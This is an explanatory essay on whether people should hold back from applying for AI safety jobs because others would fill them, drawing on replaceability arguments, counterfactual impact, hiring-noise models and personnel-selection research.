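# Should candidates hold back from AI safety jobs because someone else would fill them?

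## What is the argument for not applying, and where did it come from?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies, non-profit research groups, universities and government institutes hire people for it in technical research, policy and operations. Some people who care a great deal about the field never apply for these jobs because they expect someone at least as good to fill them.

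A software engineer who has been reading about the risks from AI might see an opening at a small non-profit that tests new models for dangerous behaviour, and decide not to apply. The work looks important and the requirements look like a fair match, but the engineer guesses that several hundred people will apply, that a few dozen of them will be stronger, and that the organisation will pick one of those. If so, another application would only take up the time of whoever had to read it.

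Shyness may have played a part, but the engineer also has an argument, and it is a respectable one:

1. What matters about my taking a job is the difference it makes: what happens if I take it, less what would have happened if I had not.
2. If I do not take this job, the employer will hire someone else.
3. That person would do the job about as well as I would, or better.
4. So my taking the job would add little to what the role achieves, and if the employer picked me by mistake over someone better, it would take something away.
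5. Applying costs me time and costs the employer time, and I could be doing other useful things.
6. So I should leave the job to the others.

The argument is not selfish, and its steps follow from one another. Whether it holds for a particular job depends on whether premises 2 and 3 are true of that job, and on how much "little" amounts to.

The conclusion covers two decisions, made at opposite ends of a hiring round. A typical round starts with a form and a CV. The employer sends the more promising applicants a work test, a short exercise that resembles the job, such as debugging code or drafting a memo. Those who do well go on to interviews, and some organisations add a work trial of many hours. The employer then makes an offer, often with a runner-up in reserve to hire if the first choice is not available. A candidate who never applies because someone else would fill the role is *withholding*.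 One who is offered the job and turns it down for the same reason is *declining an offer*. Someone who withholds has to guess whether premise 3 is true while knowing almost nothing about the other applicants. By the time of an offer, the employer has compared the applicants and put this candidate first, which is evidence against premise 3, though there may now be a runner-up the candidate can ask about.

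### Replaceability and counterfactual impact

The argument rests on two terms. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. *Replaceability* is the degree to which a role's results would be the same if the next most likely person held it. The definition is worded differently on the wiki of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). The wiki defines it by how much the results would *vary* with the next candidate. Read literally, this reverses the ordinary meaning, in which a person is more replaceable the less the results would vary.

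The standard example comes from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that developed within that movement. A surgeon performs 100 operations, each of which saves a life. If this surgeon had not taken the post, the hospital would probably have appointed another, and many of the patients would have lived anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the other surgeon would have saved 95 of them. The first surgeon's counterfactual impact is then 5 lives rather than 100. More generally, if a person's direct results are *D*, and their replacement would have achieved a fraction *r* of them, the counterfactual impact is (1 − *r*) × *D*. If the replacement would have done better, *r* is above 1 and the impact is negative, which is the second half of premise 4.

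### How 80,000 Hours promoted the idea and then apologised

80,000 Hours at first used replaceability to defend *taking* jobs. Its early post *The replaceability effect* considered someone who wants to become an investment banker and give away half the income, but who worries that banking does harm. *The replaceability effect* argued that top banking jobs have plenty of takers, so refusing one hands it to somebody else, who will probably care less about ethics and give far less away. The post also qualified the argument. It called it "only a rough sketch", said that replaceability reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and said that a second post would look at what goes wrong when everybody reasons the same way.

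William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the organisation's founders, applied the same reasoning to jobs that do good. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate called Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two-thirds of it. At the charity, she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she didn't take the job, someone else would do the work, perhaps a little less efficiently, and save nine. Sophie would therefore save only one extra life a week by taking it, whereas her donations would almost certainly not happen without her. MacAskill wanted to recommend earning to give, the movement's term for taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

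A few lines later, the same paper uses 0.5 for *r*, instead of the 0.9 in the example. MacAskill is estimating how much more good a typical graduate could do by donating than by working for a charity. He supposes that the donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half of what the graduate would have achieved in a charity job would happen anyway. Donating would therefore make 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or 40, times the difference. Sophie's work at the charity is worth one life a week if *r* is 0.9 and five if it is 0.5. MacAskill presents both values as suppositions, which is reasonable in a philosophical paper, but for somebody deciding whether to apply for a job, the answer depends mostly on which value is closer to the truth.

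The argument drew early doubts, some from inside the organisation. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis by another of the founders, Benjamin Todd, criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement, because the replacement leaves a gap somewhere else, which another person fills, and so on down a chain. The blogger Ben Kuhn accepted counterfactual reasoning in general but called the replaceability consideration "highly suspect". Todd replied in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that people did often misuse the idea to claim that a harmful career has no net direct effect, but that 80,000 Hours had never said this.

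In July 2015 Todd took some of that back in an 80,000 Hours post, *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, which described two misuses of the argument. One was to dismiss the harm a job does. The other, which was the engineer's, was to suppose that a job at a high-impact non-profit achieves little because someone else would have done it. Todd conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. Todd wrote that the argument shows that true impact is smaller than it looks but not how much smaller, because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the person displaced is free to do good elsewhere.

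Todd also worried that 80,000 Hours had been slow to correct the misreading, and that this had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He apologised for this. In *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, 80,000 Hours includes the episode in the review for June 2014 to April 2015 and expresses concern that it may have encouraged people to turn down jobs they should have accepted. Neither page includes an estimate of how many people were affected.

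Todd still thought the surgeon argument was good and lent some support to earning to give, but he no longer accepted going straight from "someone else would do it" to "so it hardly matters whether I do". He wrote that anyone who wanted to rely on replaceability would have to research the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

80,000 Hours went further in *How replaceable are top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), which found in a simple spreadsheet model that a larger pool makes the best candidate *less* replaceable when performance varies widely among the top candidates. The engineer had inferred the opposite from the several hundred rivals. The result depends on that wide variation, which 80,000 Hours thought likely, but not certain, for many of the jobs it discussed.

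### The argument after the apology

People went on reasoning this way. In July 2022 a member of the EA Forum who often talks to job-seekers reported hearing the argument about once a week. Some job-seekers said that better-suited people would probably apply. Others thought they were at best slightly better than the alternative, so applying would make only a tiny difference. Those who reasoned this way did not seem to be less skilled, and some looked likely to get the job. The member suspected that the next-best candidate was often not applying either. Someone replied that such considerations had kept them from applying for any job in the movement for many years. In 2023, 80,000 Hours interviewed one of its advisers, Alex Lawsen, about ten mistakes people make in pursuing a high-impact career, and one of them was turning away from a role for fear of being replaceable.

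A coach who works with leaders in effective altruism described a more harmful version of the argument in *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness*. Clients ask themselves whether anyone in the world might be better at their role, and conclude that if so, they could be doing serious damage by holding it. Some keep worrying about this for years after they start. The surgeon argument compares a person only with whoever would actually get the post. Almost nobody is the best person in the world for a job, so the clients' standard would rule out almost everyone. The coach knew of the 2015 correction and gave 80,000 Hours credit for it, but did not think it had reached the people who needed it.

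All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from people whom worried candidates seek out, so it is weak evidence of how common the reasoning is among everyone who reads a job advertisement. It also concerns effective altruism as a whole, not just AI safety. But it does show that the argument persisted for many years after it was retracted.

The job market gave people some reason to believe this argument. The highest-scoring post on the EA Forum's *Hiring* page, which collects the site's posts about recruitment, is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an anonymous account from February 2019. The writer had a strong CV, applied for twenty positions and got none of them. In August 2020 another contributor, with that account in mind, described two ways of looking at the problem.

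On the first view, anyone with even a chance of being the best fit should apply. Performance in many roles varies enormously and people are bad at judging their own aptitude, so discouraging applicants will lose some very strong but modest ones. Employers are also slow to dismiss people who do badly, so it is worth searching widely before hiring.

The second view holds that a large share of the movement's most committed members want to work at its organisations, and that they are a talented group. If an average graduate of a top university could do a job, qualified people will apply for it, and any given reader should expect one of them to get it. Readers who are told otherwise may spend the early years of their careers on a plan that probably won't work, and feel misled afterwards. On this view, they would do better to look for things that few others will do, such as donating or founding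 a new organisation.

These two views differ more on career planning than on whether the engineer should apply. The second gives the engineer good reason to expect a rejection and keep other plans going, but not much reason to hold back an application, unless applying takes a lot of time or money or the employer is likely to choose badly. The usual advice takes the first view and adds a point about timing. In an April 2022 forum post, *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash suggest that people looking for work apply for about 20 things a year, and that people who aren't looking apply for about 5. The hard thinking can wait until there is an offer, or perhaps a work trial long enough to be a real burden, and applicants will often learn something about their fit for the role along the way.

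### Refusing a job because the work does harm

In the autumn of 2026 a different argument for staying out of certain safety jobs became prominent. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside these companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. A month earlier, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) had given similar reasons for moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. Benton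 argued that the companies are on course to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, and that competition pushes all of them to underinvest in safety.

Neither case depends on who else would do the job. A researcher whom Bengio persuades should leave even if no one could take over the work. The engineer who closed the page, by contrast, thinks the job is well worth doing and wants the best person to have it. Bengio is also asking for more candidates elsewhere. The letter says that LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and similar non-profits are short of time and people.

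A would-be banker can also use replaceability to excuse harmful work, on the grounds that someone less careful would otherwise do it. Todd replied in his 2015 post that most moral theories that look beyond consequences hold that you should not harm someone even if the harm is coming to them anyway. His example was that knowing a hitman is about to shoot someone does not make it acceptable to shoot that person first.

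## Can a candidate judge better than the employer who should get the job?

The engineer was guessing that the employer would pick someone stronger, without having met the other candidates. If the guess is right, the employer turns the engineer down and hires whoever it would have hired anyway, and the application has only taken some time. Applying changes who gets the job only if the employer ranks the engineer first. Someone who worries about displacing a better candidate therefore needs to know how good they are likely to be *given that the employer has picked them*, which may be quite different from how good they think they are today.

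Employers make mistakes, and a weak candidate can do well by luck. Whether this is enough to save the engineer's argument depends on how much luck affects hiring and which candidates it helps.

### A model of hiring with noise

Suppose that applicants' true ability at a job follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the average. (About two-thirds of applicants are within one standard deviation.) The employer can't see ability. It sees a score:

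score = ability + noise

The *reliability of selection*, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. It ranges from 0, where choosing by score is no better than drawing lots, to 1, where the scores reflect ability perfectly. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same definition in a mathematical model of how errors pass through hiring rounds and review panels.

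When somebody scores well above average, part of the excess is probably luck, and the best estimate of their ability keeps only a fraction *r* of it. The same goes for the runner-up, so:

expected lead in ability = *r* × (first choice's score − runner-up's score)

The first choice has the higher score by definition, and *r* is never negative. Noise therefore shrinks the expected lead without reversing it.

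If an employer scores 100 applicants with an *r* of 0.25, three-quarters of the variation in scores is luck. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula by which the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest 2.15. With this much noise, scores spread twice as widely as ability, so the first choice scores about 5.0 standard deviations of ability above the mean and the runner-up about 4.3. Multiplying each by 0.25 gives expected abilities of 1.25 and 1.07, a lead of 0.18 standard deviations.

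That lead is small, and it is an average. Each person's true ability varies around its estimate with a variance of 1 − *r*, so the difference between the two people has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.75), or about 1.22. If that difference is normally distributed with a mean of 0.18, the first choice is better about 56% of the time, and the runner-up would have been better in the other 44% of cases.

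A person who gets this job and feels overrated is right. Their score is 5.0 and their expected ability is 1.25, so the employer has overestimated them by nearly 3.8 standard deviations. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the top scorer in a noisy comparison to have had the most luck. But the employer has also overestimated the runner-up, by about 3.2 standard deviations. After correcting for both errors, the person hired is still expected to be better than the runner-up, by a quarter of the gap between their scores.

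The engineer was also right that stronger people would apply. In this example, about 17 of the other 99 applicants, on average, would do the job better than the person who gets it, and the best applicant gets it only about one time in ten. But the employer can't tell who they are, so if the first choice had not applied, the job would have gone to the runner-up, who is on average slightly worse.

So premise 3, that the next person would do the job about as well or better, is half right, because under these assumptions the runner-up would do it about as well. The expected difference from one more application is even smaller. An average applicant has a 1% chance of coming first, so applying raises the expected ability of whoever gets the job by about 0.0018 standard deviations. The job-seekers who spoke of a tiny difference had a point, but the model does not support the fear of doing harm,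 because the difference is a gain.

### How much luck is there in real hiring?

An *r* of 0.25 slightly overstates how well employers judge candidates. Psychologists who study hiring measure the correlation between candidates' results on a selection method and their later job performance, and *r* is the square of that correlation. The standard figures used to come from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the true correlations are "considerably lower than previously thought".

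The error was in how much researchers adjusted the correlation upwards. They adjust it because people an employer has already hired differ from one another less than applicants do, which makes a test look less useful than it is. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants and followed them into the job, where it can be large. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired on some other basis, and for them the adjustment should usually have been small. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on what this means for employers, gives the correlations below. The other columns follow from the model, for a pool of 100.

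| Selection method | Correlation with performance | *r* | Expected lead over runner-up (standard deviations) | Chance that the first choice is truly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Combinations of methods, on average | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 55% |
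| Worked example | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 56% |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers against a fixed standard. This is the best single method of predicting job performance on average, but its accuracy varies a lot. In roughly one setting in ten, the correlation between interview scores and performance would be below 0.18. Years of experience correlate with performance at only 0.07, so a candidate who holds back because others have more experience is relying on one of the weakest predictors that Sackett and colleagues list.

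None of these figures comes from AI safety organisations. The combinations draw on cognitive tests, personality tests, biographical questionnaires, integrity tests and structured interviews, whereas a safety organisation is more likely to combine a work test with interviews and perhaps a trial. Some psychologists think the new estimate for cognitive tests is too low, but this makes little difference here, because the combinations average 0.51 on the older figures and 0.47 on the new ones. A newer analysis, *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, found that leaving out cognitive tests generally reduces accuracy little or not at all.

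Given these numbers, a sceptic may ask why anyone should defer to the employer at all. A commenter on the EA Forum wondered how often the same person would be hired if an organisation reran a hiring round with the same applicants but different work-test questions. Even with a reliability of 0.9 or more, the SAT, the American university admissions test, has enough measurement error that it probably couldn't pick out the single best student in a sizeable group of good ones. The commenter doubted that most hiring rounds are as reliable as the SAT.

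In the worked example, the same person would win a rerun only about 4% of the time if all the luck were redrawn. The nearest real experiment took place in 2021, when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, almost the same as the 49.5% in a smaller experiment in 2014. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Disagreement also rises as the standard for acceptance goes up, so it would probably be higher still in a contest with a hundred entrants and one winner.

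*Employment Interview Reliability*, which pools 125 estimates, puts the agreement between interviewers at 0.74 when they share a panel and 0.44 when they see the candidate separately. The second figure is a better guide to whether an employer would reach the same judgment if it repeated the interviews, because members of one panel all hear the same answers, and the candidate might do better or worse on another day.

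The sceptic is right that being chosen is weak evidence of being the best candidate, but that doesn't support holding back. If the employer ran the selection again, it would usually choose someone else, who would on average be no better. And a candidate who holds back doesn't cause a new selection, because the employer moves to the next person on its existing list.

### Jobs in which a few people are far better

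A lead of 0.18 standard deviations hardly matters in a job that most applicants would do about equally well, but it matters more if the best people produce several times as much as the rest. Robert Wiblin built the 2019 spreadsheet model for 80,000 Hours to compare these two cases. He drew random pools of applicants, first from a normal distribution and then from a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. In the log-normal case, a few people far outproduce everybody else. Incomes and academic citations follow a similar pattern.

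As the pool grew, the gap between the top two applicants levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations with the normal distribution but kept widening with the log-normal. A bigger pool has more people close behind the leader, but it is also more likely to include someone exceptional, and in Wiblin's log-normal pools the second effect was larger.

Some employers had told 80,000 Hours that losing their top candidate was a serious setback, which fits the log-normal model. One organisation, which was trying to hire ten people at once, had the opposite impression: it had many similar candidates and found it hard to choose between them. Both impressions could be accurate, because in the log-normal model the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Anyone hired in an intake of ten displaces the eleventh applicant, who is very nearly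 as good as someone who only just got in.

Wiblin listed several reasons for caution. He was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence suggests that output is close to normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine. He suspected much wider differences in academic research, though citation counts probably exaggerate them. The people who apply may also differ less than they do in the model, since those who would be bad at the job don't bother and the overqualified look for something more senior. The model also draws each new applicant from the same pool as the earlier ones, so if the keenest people with the best fit apply first, later applications are worth less than it implies. But 80,000 Hours had often found that the best candidates needed strong encouragement because they were busy or underestimated their abilities.

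In the main version of the model, the employer also assessed everyone's productivity perfectly. Wiblin later added an error that typically multiplied each assessment by between 0.4 and 2.2, and found, as he had expected, that the gaps shrank.

That shrinkage weakens the headline result more than it may seem to. Wiblin noted that the gap stops growing with the pool if sigma, the spread of the underlying bell curve, is as low as 0.4. Noise has a similar effect to lowering sigma, because the employer can predict only part of the spread. The effective sigma is the original sigma multiplied by the square root of *r*. If sigma is 1 and *r* is 0.25, the effective sigma is 0.5, and the expected gap still widens as more people apply, but slowly. At an *r* of 0.16, it would not widen at all. In the 100-person example, the first choice would produce about 20% more than the runner-up, compared with about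 43% if the scores were perfect. A 20% difference is worth having in an important job, but it is far from making the first choice irreplaceable.

Later research found some enormous differences in results. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the companies' total market value. Everyone can see these differences afterwards, but some of them must come from timing and luck, and a hiring round benefits only from the part that somebody could have predicted. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) makes the same distinction when it advises employers to invest heavily in advertising and selection where performance is both very unequal and at least partly predictable.

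### When the first choice is probably worse

So far we have assumed that the noise is the same for everyone and favours nobody. If either assumption fails, the top-ranked candidate can have a negative expected lead.

The employer may be biased. Suppose the first choice scores 0.72 points higher than the runner-up, the average gap in the worked example, but interviewers unconsciously add half a point for the first choice's background and take off half a point for the runner-up's. Without the bias, the runner-up would have been 0.28 points ahead. Multiplying by *r* gives the runner-up an expected lead of 0.07. Adding interviewers may not help, because averaging their scores removes only the errors they don't share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would.

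The same arithmetic gives candidates a reason to apply if employers are biased against them, because they had to perform better to get the same score. In one of Arbuzov's examples, few applicants would succeed and a biased selector admits the top tenth. Among those admitted, the true success rate averages 34% for the disfavoured group and 18% for the favoured group. A candidate who suspects that employers underrate people like them, but gets an offer anyway, is probably better than the runner-up by more than the scores show.

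Unequal noise can also reverse the lead, even when nobody is biased. The employer may know the runner-up's work well but have only a short interview and an unfamiliar CV for the first choice. If *r* is 0.15 for the first choice and 0.25 for the runner-up, scores of 5.0 and 4.3 imply abilities of 0.75 and 1.07. The first choice is then about 0.3 behind, because a very high score from a poor measurement is more likely to be a fluke. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. When an employer selects fewer than half of the applicants by raw score, it takes too many from whichever of two groups it measures less precisely, and making it select from both groups at the same rate raises the expected quality of its choices. An employer that knows how noisy each score is can correct for this itself by giving noisier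 scores less weight.

Finally, the candidate may know something that the employer doesn't. They may have seen the work-test questions beforehand, had a friend's help with a memo that impressed the employer, or be planning to leave within the year. Facts like these are good evidence that the process has overrated them, and much stronger evidence than a general feeling of not being good enough.

### What candidates know about themselves

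People can judge their own abilities to some extent. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance. For work skills, the averages ran from 0.19 to 0.36. Self-ratings were more accurate for familiar tasks, simple tasks and specific skills. Someone who has never worked in AI safety and asks "am I good enough?" is asking a general question about unfamiliar, complex work.

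So the typical self-rating is a little better than an unstructured interview and clearly worse than a good combination of methods. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work, finds that other people's predictions about a person are sometimes more accurate than the person's own. Judging whether someone better will get the job is harder than self-assessment, because candidates have to compare themselves with rivals they can't see, while the employer has everyone's work test.

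Self-doubt still carries some information, which can matter when selection is this noisy. Suppose the first choice in the worked example rates themselves a full standard deviation below the average applicant's self-rating, and that such ratings correlate with performance at 0.22, a typical figure for work skills. If the doubts reflect something the employer missed, combining the two estimates erases the first choice's lead of 0.18 and leaves the two candidates about level. At two standard deviations below average, the first choice would be about 0.2 behind. This supports the engineer's position, but only when the doubts add something the employer didn't know. If a candidate feels inadequate because of a thin CV, the employer has already taken that CV into account, and counting it again would be a mistake.

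It also assumes that the doubts track ability as well as self-ratings usually do, but there is reason to think many don't in this field. *Let's talk about impostor syndrome in AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who works with people in the field, describes impostor syndrome, the persistent feeling of being less competent than others believe, as quite common there. The problems are very hard, many of the people are exceptionally able, and far more newcomers arrive than the field can absorb. The coach whose clients asked whether anyone in the world might do their job better considered replaceability a primary cause of impostor syndrome and indecision in effective altruism. Neither account shows how common the feeling is, but if the argument for holding back itself makes people doubt their ability, those doubts are not evidence that the argument is true.

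*Flawed Self-Assessment* found that people overrate themselves on average. That doesn't necessarily mean candidates should be more cautious about applying. An employer will probably notice when an applicant has overrated themselves, but can't correct the mistake of someone who underrates themselves and never applies.

The experience of the forum user who had applied for no jobs in the movement for many years shows how such a guess can go wrong. Surveys of readers of LessWrong, a forum whose membership overlaps with effective altruism, had put their average IQ at 140 or a little above. The user's own scores were around 135, so they reasoned that they would almost never be the top candidate for anything. Later they found a new analysis that put the average nearer 128. They wrote that this made them above average and reversed the whole consideration.

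## What does the person you would displace do instead?

Being slightly better than the runner-up does not settle whether you should take a job, because it also matters what each of you would do otherwise. Someone replying at length to the forum advice to just apply argues for holding back on these grounds.

The commenter had done charity work for about 12 years, at times almost alone, without losing motivation. They were fairly secure financially, had health insurance and did not plan to have children. Many of their friends were in a weaker position, and lack of money was a big reason some had left effective altruism or taken a few years off. The commenter thought perhaps half of these friends were smarter or better suited to various jobs.

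If the commenter applied and got an offer, the person who missed out would probably need a salary and colleagues more than the commenter does to keep doing altruistic work. When their savings ran out, they might settle for an ordinary job in industry. Someone displaced from an AI safety job might do something worse and take up *capabilities work*, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. The commenter wondered which current safety researchers would be building dangerous systems if the commenter had taken their jobs.

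From this the commenter concluded that people who are unusually likely to stay solvent and motivated, and to do something useful without the job, should not apply, and that everyone else should. Under a revised version in the same discussion, people at average risk of giving up should probably apply too, and anyone choosing between positions should weight them by how neglected they are. A project that nobody else would pursue for a long time gets a weight of 1,000; a neglected role, perhaps at a little-known new organisation, gets 100; a management or operations role gets 10, because it makes room for other people; and everything else gets 1.

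This argument is stronger than the engineer's, which depended on the fear that someone better would otherwise get the job. The commenter shared that fear, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a steady person could be the best applicant and still do more good by leaving the job to someone else.

Drescher (2026), in *Dawn Drescher’s Quick takes*, writes that, for similar reasons, she almost always avoided applying for jobs in effective altruism over 12 years, though they often looked like dream jobs. She feared displacing the best candidate, who might then go into mainstream work or, at worst, capabilities work. She had already earned to give for many years and thought she could continue.

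By May 2026 Drescher doubted parts of this. She found it odd to assume that someone would be a better candidate than her and also lose their commitment more easily. She thought she might drift herself, towards something like therapy, because helping people one at a time appeals to her. Friends who hire for charities had also told her that some applicants lie about their qualifications, so the person who took the job in her place might be one of them. On her forum profile, she now says she is looking for grantmaking roles in AI safety.

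Her point about commitment is a good reply to the worry about drift, since employers look for commitment and a strong candidate probably has more of it than most. It helps less with the worry about money, because doing well on a work test has little to do with how much someone has saved. The forum commenter counted their own steadiness only as a reason to do without the job, but steadiness is also useful in the job itself. An employer gets more from someone who will stay for ten years than from someone equally skilled who may leave after two.

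### Amy and Bob

An article on how people with shared aims can coordinate, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, takes a more hopeful view of the runner-up. Amy takes an opportunity that Bob would probably have taken if she hadn't. If Bob was certain to take it, and would have done it equally well, Amy's counterfactual impact is zero. But Bob is now free to do something else. If he wants roughly what Amy wants, his next-best option is probably worth a good deal by her standards too, so 80,000 Hours adds a third term:

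Amy's impact = value of the opportunity − value that would have happened anyway + value of what Bob is freed to do

The two corrections partly cancel out. If Bob was more likely to take the job, Amy adds less by doing it, but she is also more likely to have freed him for other work. Her impact will usually still be smaller than the full value of the job, because Bob's second choice is probably less valuable than his first and he may not share all her aims.

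80,000 Hours also says Amy can ignore the third term if Bob doesn't share her aims and would otherwise do something of little value. The forum commenter thought Bob would often do little of value even if he shared her aims, because he would run out of money.

The formula measures Amy's impact in the job. To decide whether to take it, she must also subtract her *fallback*, which is what she would do if she did not get the role. If she takes the job, the world gets her results in it plus Bob's fallback. If she doesn't, and Bob does, it gets his results plus her fallback. The difference is:

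gain from Amy taking the job = (Amy's results − Bob's results) + (Bob's fallback − Amy's fallback)

She should take the job if the total is above zero. If she and Bob would do it about equally well, it should go to whoever gives up less elsewhere by taking it. That person has the *comparative advantage*, and may not be the one who is best at the job. In an example from 80,000 Hours, someone who is good at software engineering and average at operations is choosing between an engineering job, with donations from the salary, and an operations role at a non-profit. It is better for them to take the operations role if the other person who might fill it could earn and donate more in finance than they could in engineering.

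The same test works for deciding whether to apply, as long as applying takes little time or effort. An application changes who gets the job only if it comes first, so the decision depends on whether that change would be an improvement.

### How likely does the bad outcome have to be?

Suppose you would do 10 units more good in the job than the runner-up, and your fallback is worth 30. The runner-up's fallback is worth 40 if they find other safety work and minus 20 if they take capabilities work. If they are certain to stay in safety, your taking the job is better by 10 + 40 − 30, or 20. If they are certain to go into capabilities, it is worse by 40. In between, with a chance *c* of capabilities work:

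gain = 10 + 40(1 − *c*) − 20*c* − 30 = 20 − 60*c*

Taking the job is better only if *c* is below one third. That limit moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Take the job if the chance of capabilities work is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| You are no better than the runner-up | 17% |
| Your lead is 20 | 50% |
| Your fallback is worth 45 | 8% |
| Your fallback is worth 0 | 83% |
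| The runner-up's capabilities work is worth −2 | 48% |

Because hiring is noisy, your advantage over the runner-up will often be small. Many decisions will then depend on what each of you would do without the job, so the commenter was right to focus on that.

The argument for holding back doesn't depend on the runner-up going into capabilities work. If the runner-up would take an ordinary job, valued at 0, unless they found other safety work, then taking the job is better only if they have more than a 50% chance of finding some.

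However, the commenter applied replaceability to safety jobs but not to capabilities jobs. A frontier AI company also has plenty of applicants, so a runner-up who joins one probably displaces another engineer. If that engineer would have done nine-tenths of the same harm, the runner-up's work there is worth −2 instead of −20, as in the last row of the table. This is only a forecast of consequences, and it doesn't excuse the runner-up. Todd's objection to doing harm that would happen anyway still applies.

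### When the runner-up displaces someone else

A runner-up who finds another safety job may displace someone there too, say Carol. If the runner-up would achieve 40 in that job and Carol would have achieved 35, the runner-up's move adds only 5, plus whatever Carol does instead. If Carol takes an ordinary job worth 0, the total is 10 + 5 − 30, or −15. You would then do more good by not taking the job, even though the runner-up has found good work in the field.

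Todd described this chain of replacements in his 2012 thesis, and where it ends matters most. If the number of safety jobs is fixed and all of them would be filled anyway, each person who enters the field pushes someone else out, usually someone much further down the chain than the runner-up. If Carol takes a role that would have stayed empty, her work there counts in full. Most of the money donated by someone earning to give also counts, because the person they displace at a bank or software company would probably have given away very little.

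The value of your own fallback needs the same correction. The 30 is probably about right if it comes from donations. But if it comes from another safety job that someone else would have done nearly as well, 30 is too high, and the case for holding back is weaker than it looked.

One forum contributor simulated how much this can matter by comparing a field of 1,000 people and 100 jobs with a field of 100 people and 10 jobs, with talent spread the same way in both. Someone who could get a job in either should have no general preference, and when everyone's work was counted, the larger field was the better choice 49% of the time. People who compared themselves only with their immediate replacement would have chosen it just 26% of the time, because the next person down in a small field tends to be further behind, which makes a job there look more valuable than it is. People who compared themselves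 with the weakest person who could get any job in the field would have chosen the larger field 53% of the time, which is close to correct. The simulation assumes that people move smoothly between jobs as vacancies open and that employers always pick the best person, so it illustrates the logic better than it estimates the size of the effect.

### When the runner-up has different priorities

Amy's calculation also assumes that Bob's next job is worth something to her. Another forum contributor pointed out that people who want to do good often disagree about what matters most. Someone who takes a job from a person with other priorities may mainly be helping that person's favourite cause. In the example, suppose the runner-up is certain to find work worth 40 by their own standards but only 20 by yours. The gain from taking the job is then 10 + 20 − 30, or zero. If you value their work any less,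 it is better to leave them the job and carry on with your fallback.

The discount tends to grow along the chain. If 10% of a movement puts your cause first, you can expect roughly 10% agreement from someone many steps along. A commenter replied that agreement is likely to be much higher at the first step, because a person who applied for the same job probably cares about similar things. The contributor accepted this, but thought the first step often matters less, since the runner-up may move to another job that would have been filled anyway.

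This argument is strongest for roles that serve many causes, such as raising money for a range of charities or advising people on their careers, because the other applicants may have very different aims. It is weaker at an organisation that works only on AI safety, though people in that field disagree too. For example, anyone who accepts Bengio's case against safety work inside frontier companies will see little value in a runner-up joining a safety team at one, even if the runner-up thinks it is the best place to work.

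The contributor also considered using the argument deviously, by applying to organisations whose cause you care about least so that the people you displace move to causes you prefer. They rejected this, partly because you would have to mislead the employer about your commitment.

### What do rejected candidates do next?

Someone who co-wrote the advice to just apply replied to the forum commenter that people who narrowly miss an offer quite often get another good one at about the same time, and that it probably suits them better. Employers sometimes recommend these candidates to other organisations. Anyone who follows the advice will also be applying to many places, which improves their chances of getting a job. In some rounds nobody is displaced, because the employer hires an extra person or leaves the role empty.

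The commenter, who had hired for only two roles, was not convinced. In one round, the organisation made offers to both of the two clear front-runners. In the other, two or three people tied for first. The organisation tried to help the candidates it rejected, but as far as the commenter knew, this hadn't achieved much, and they imagined that most employers could do no better. The commenter also wanted more than an assurance that precautions were in place before giving five or ten years to a job, since they had alternatives without that risk.

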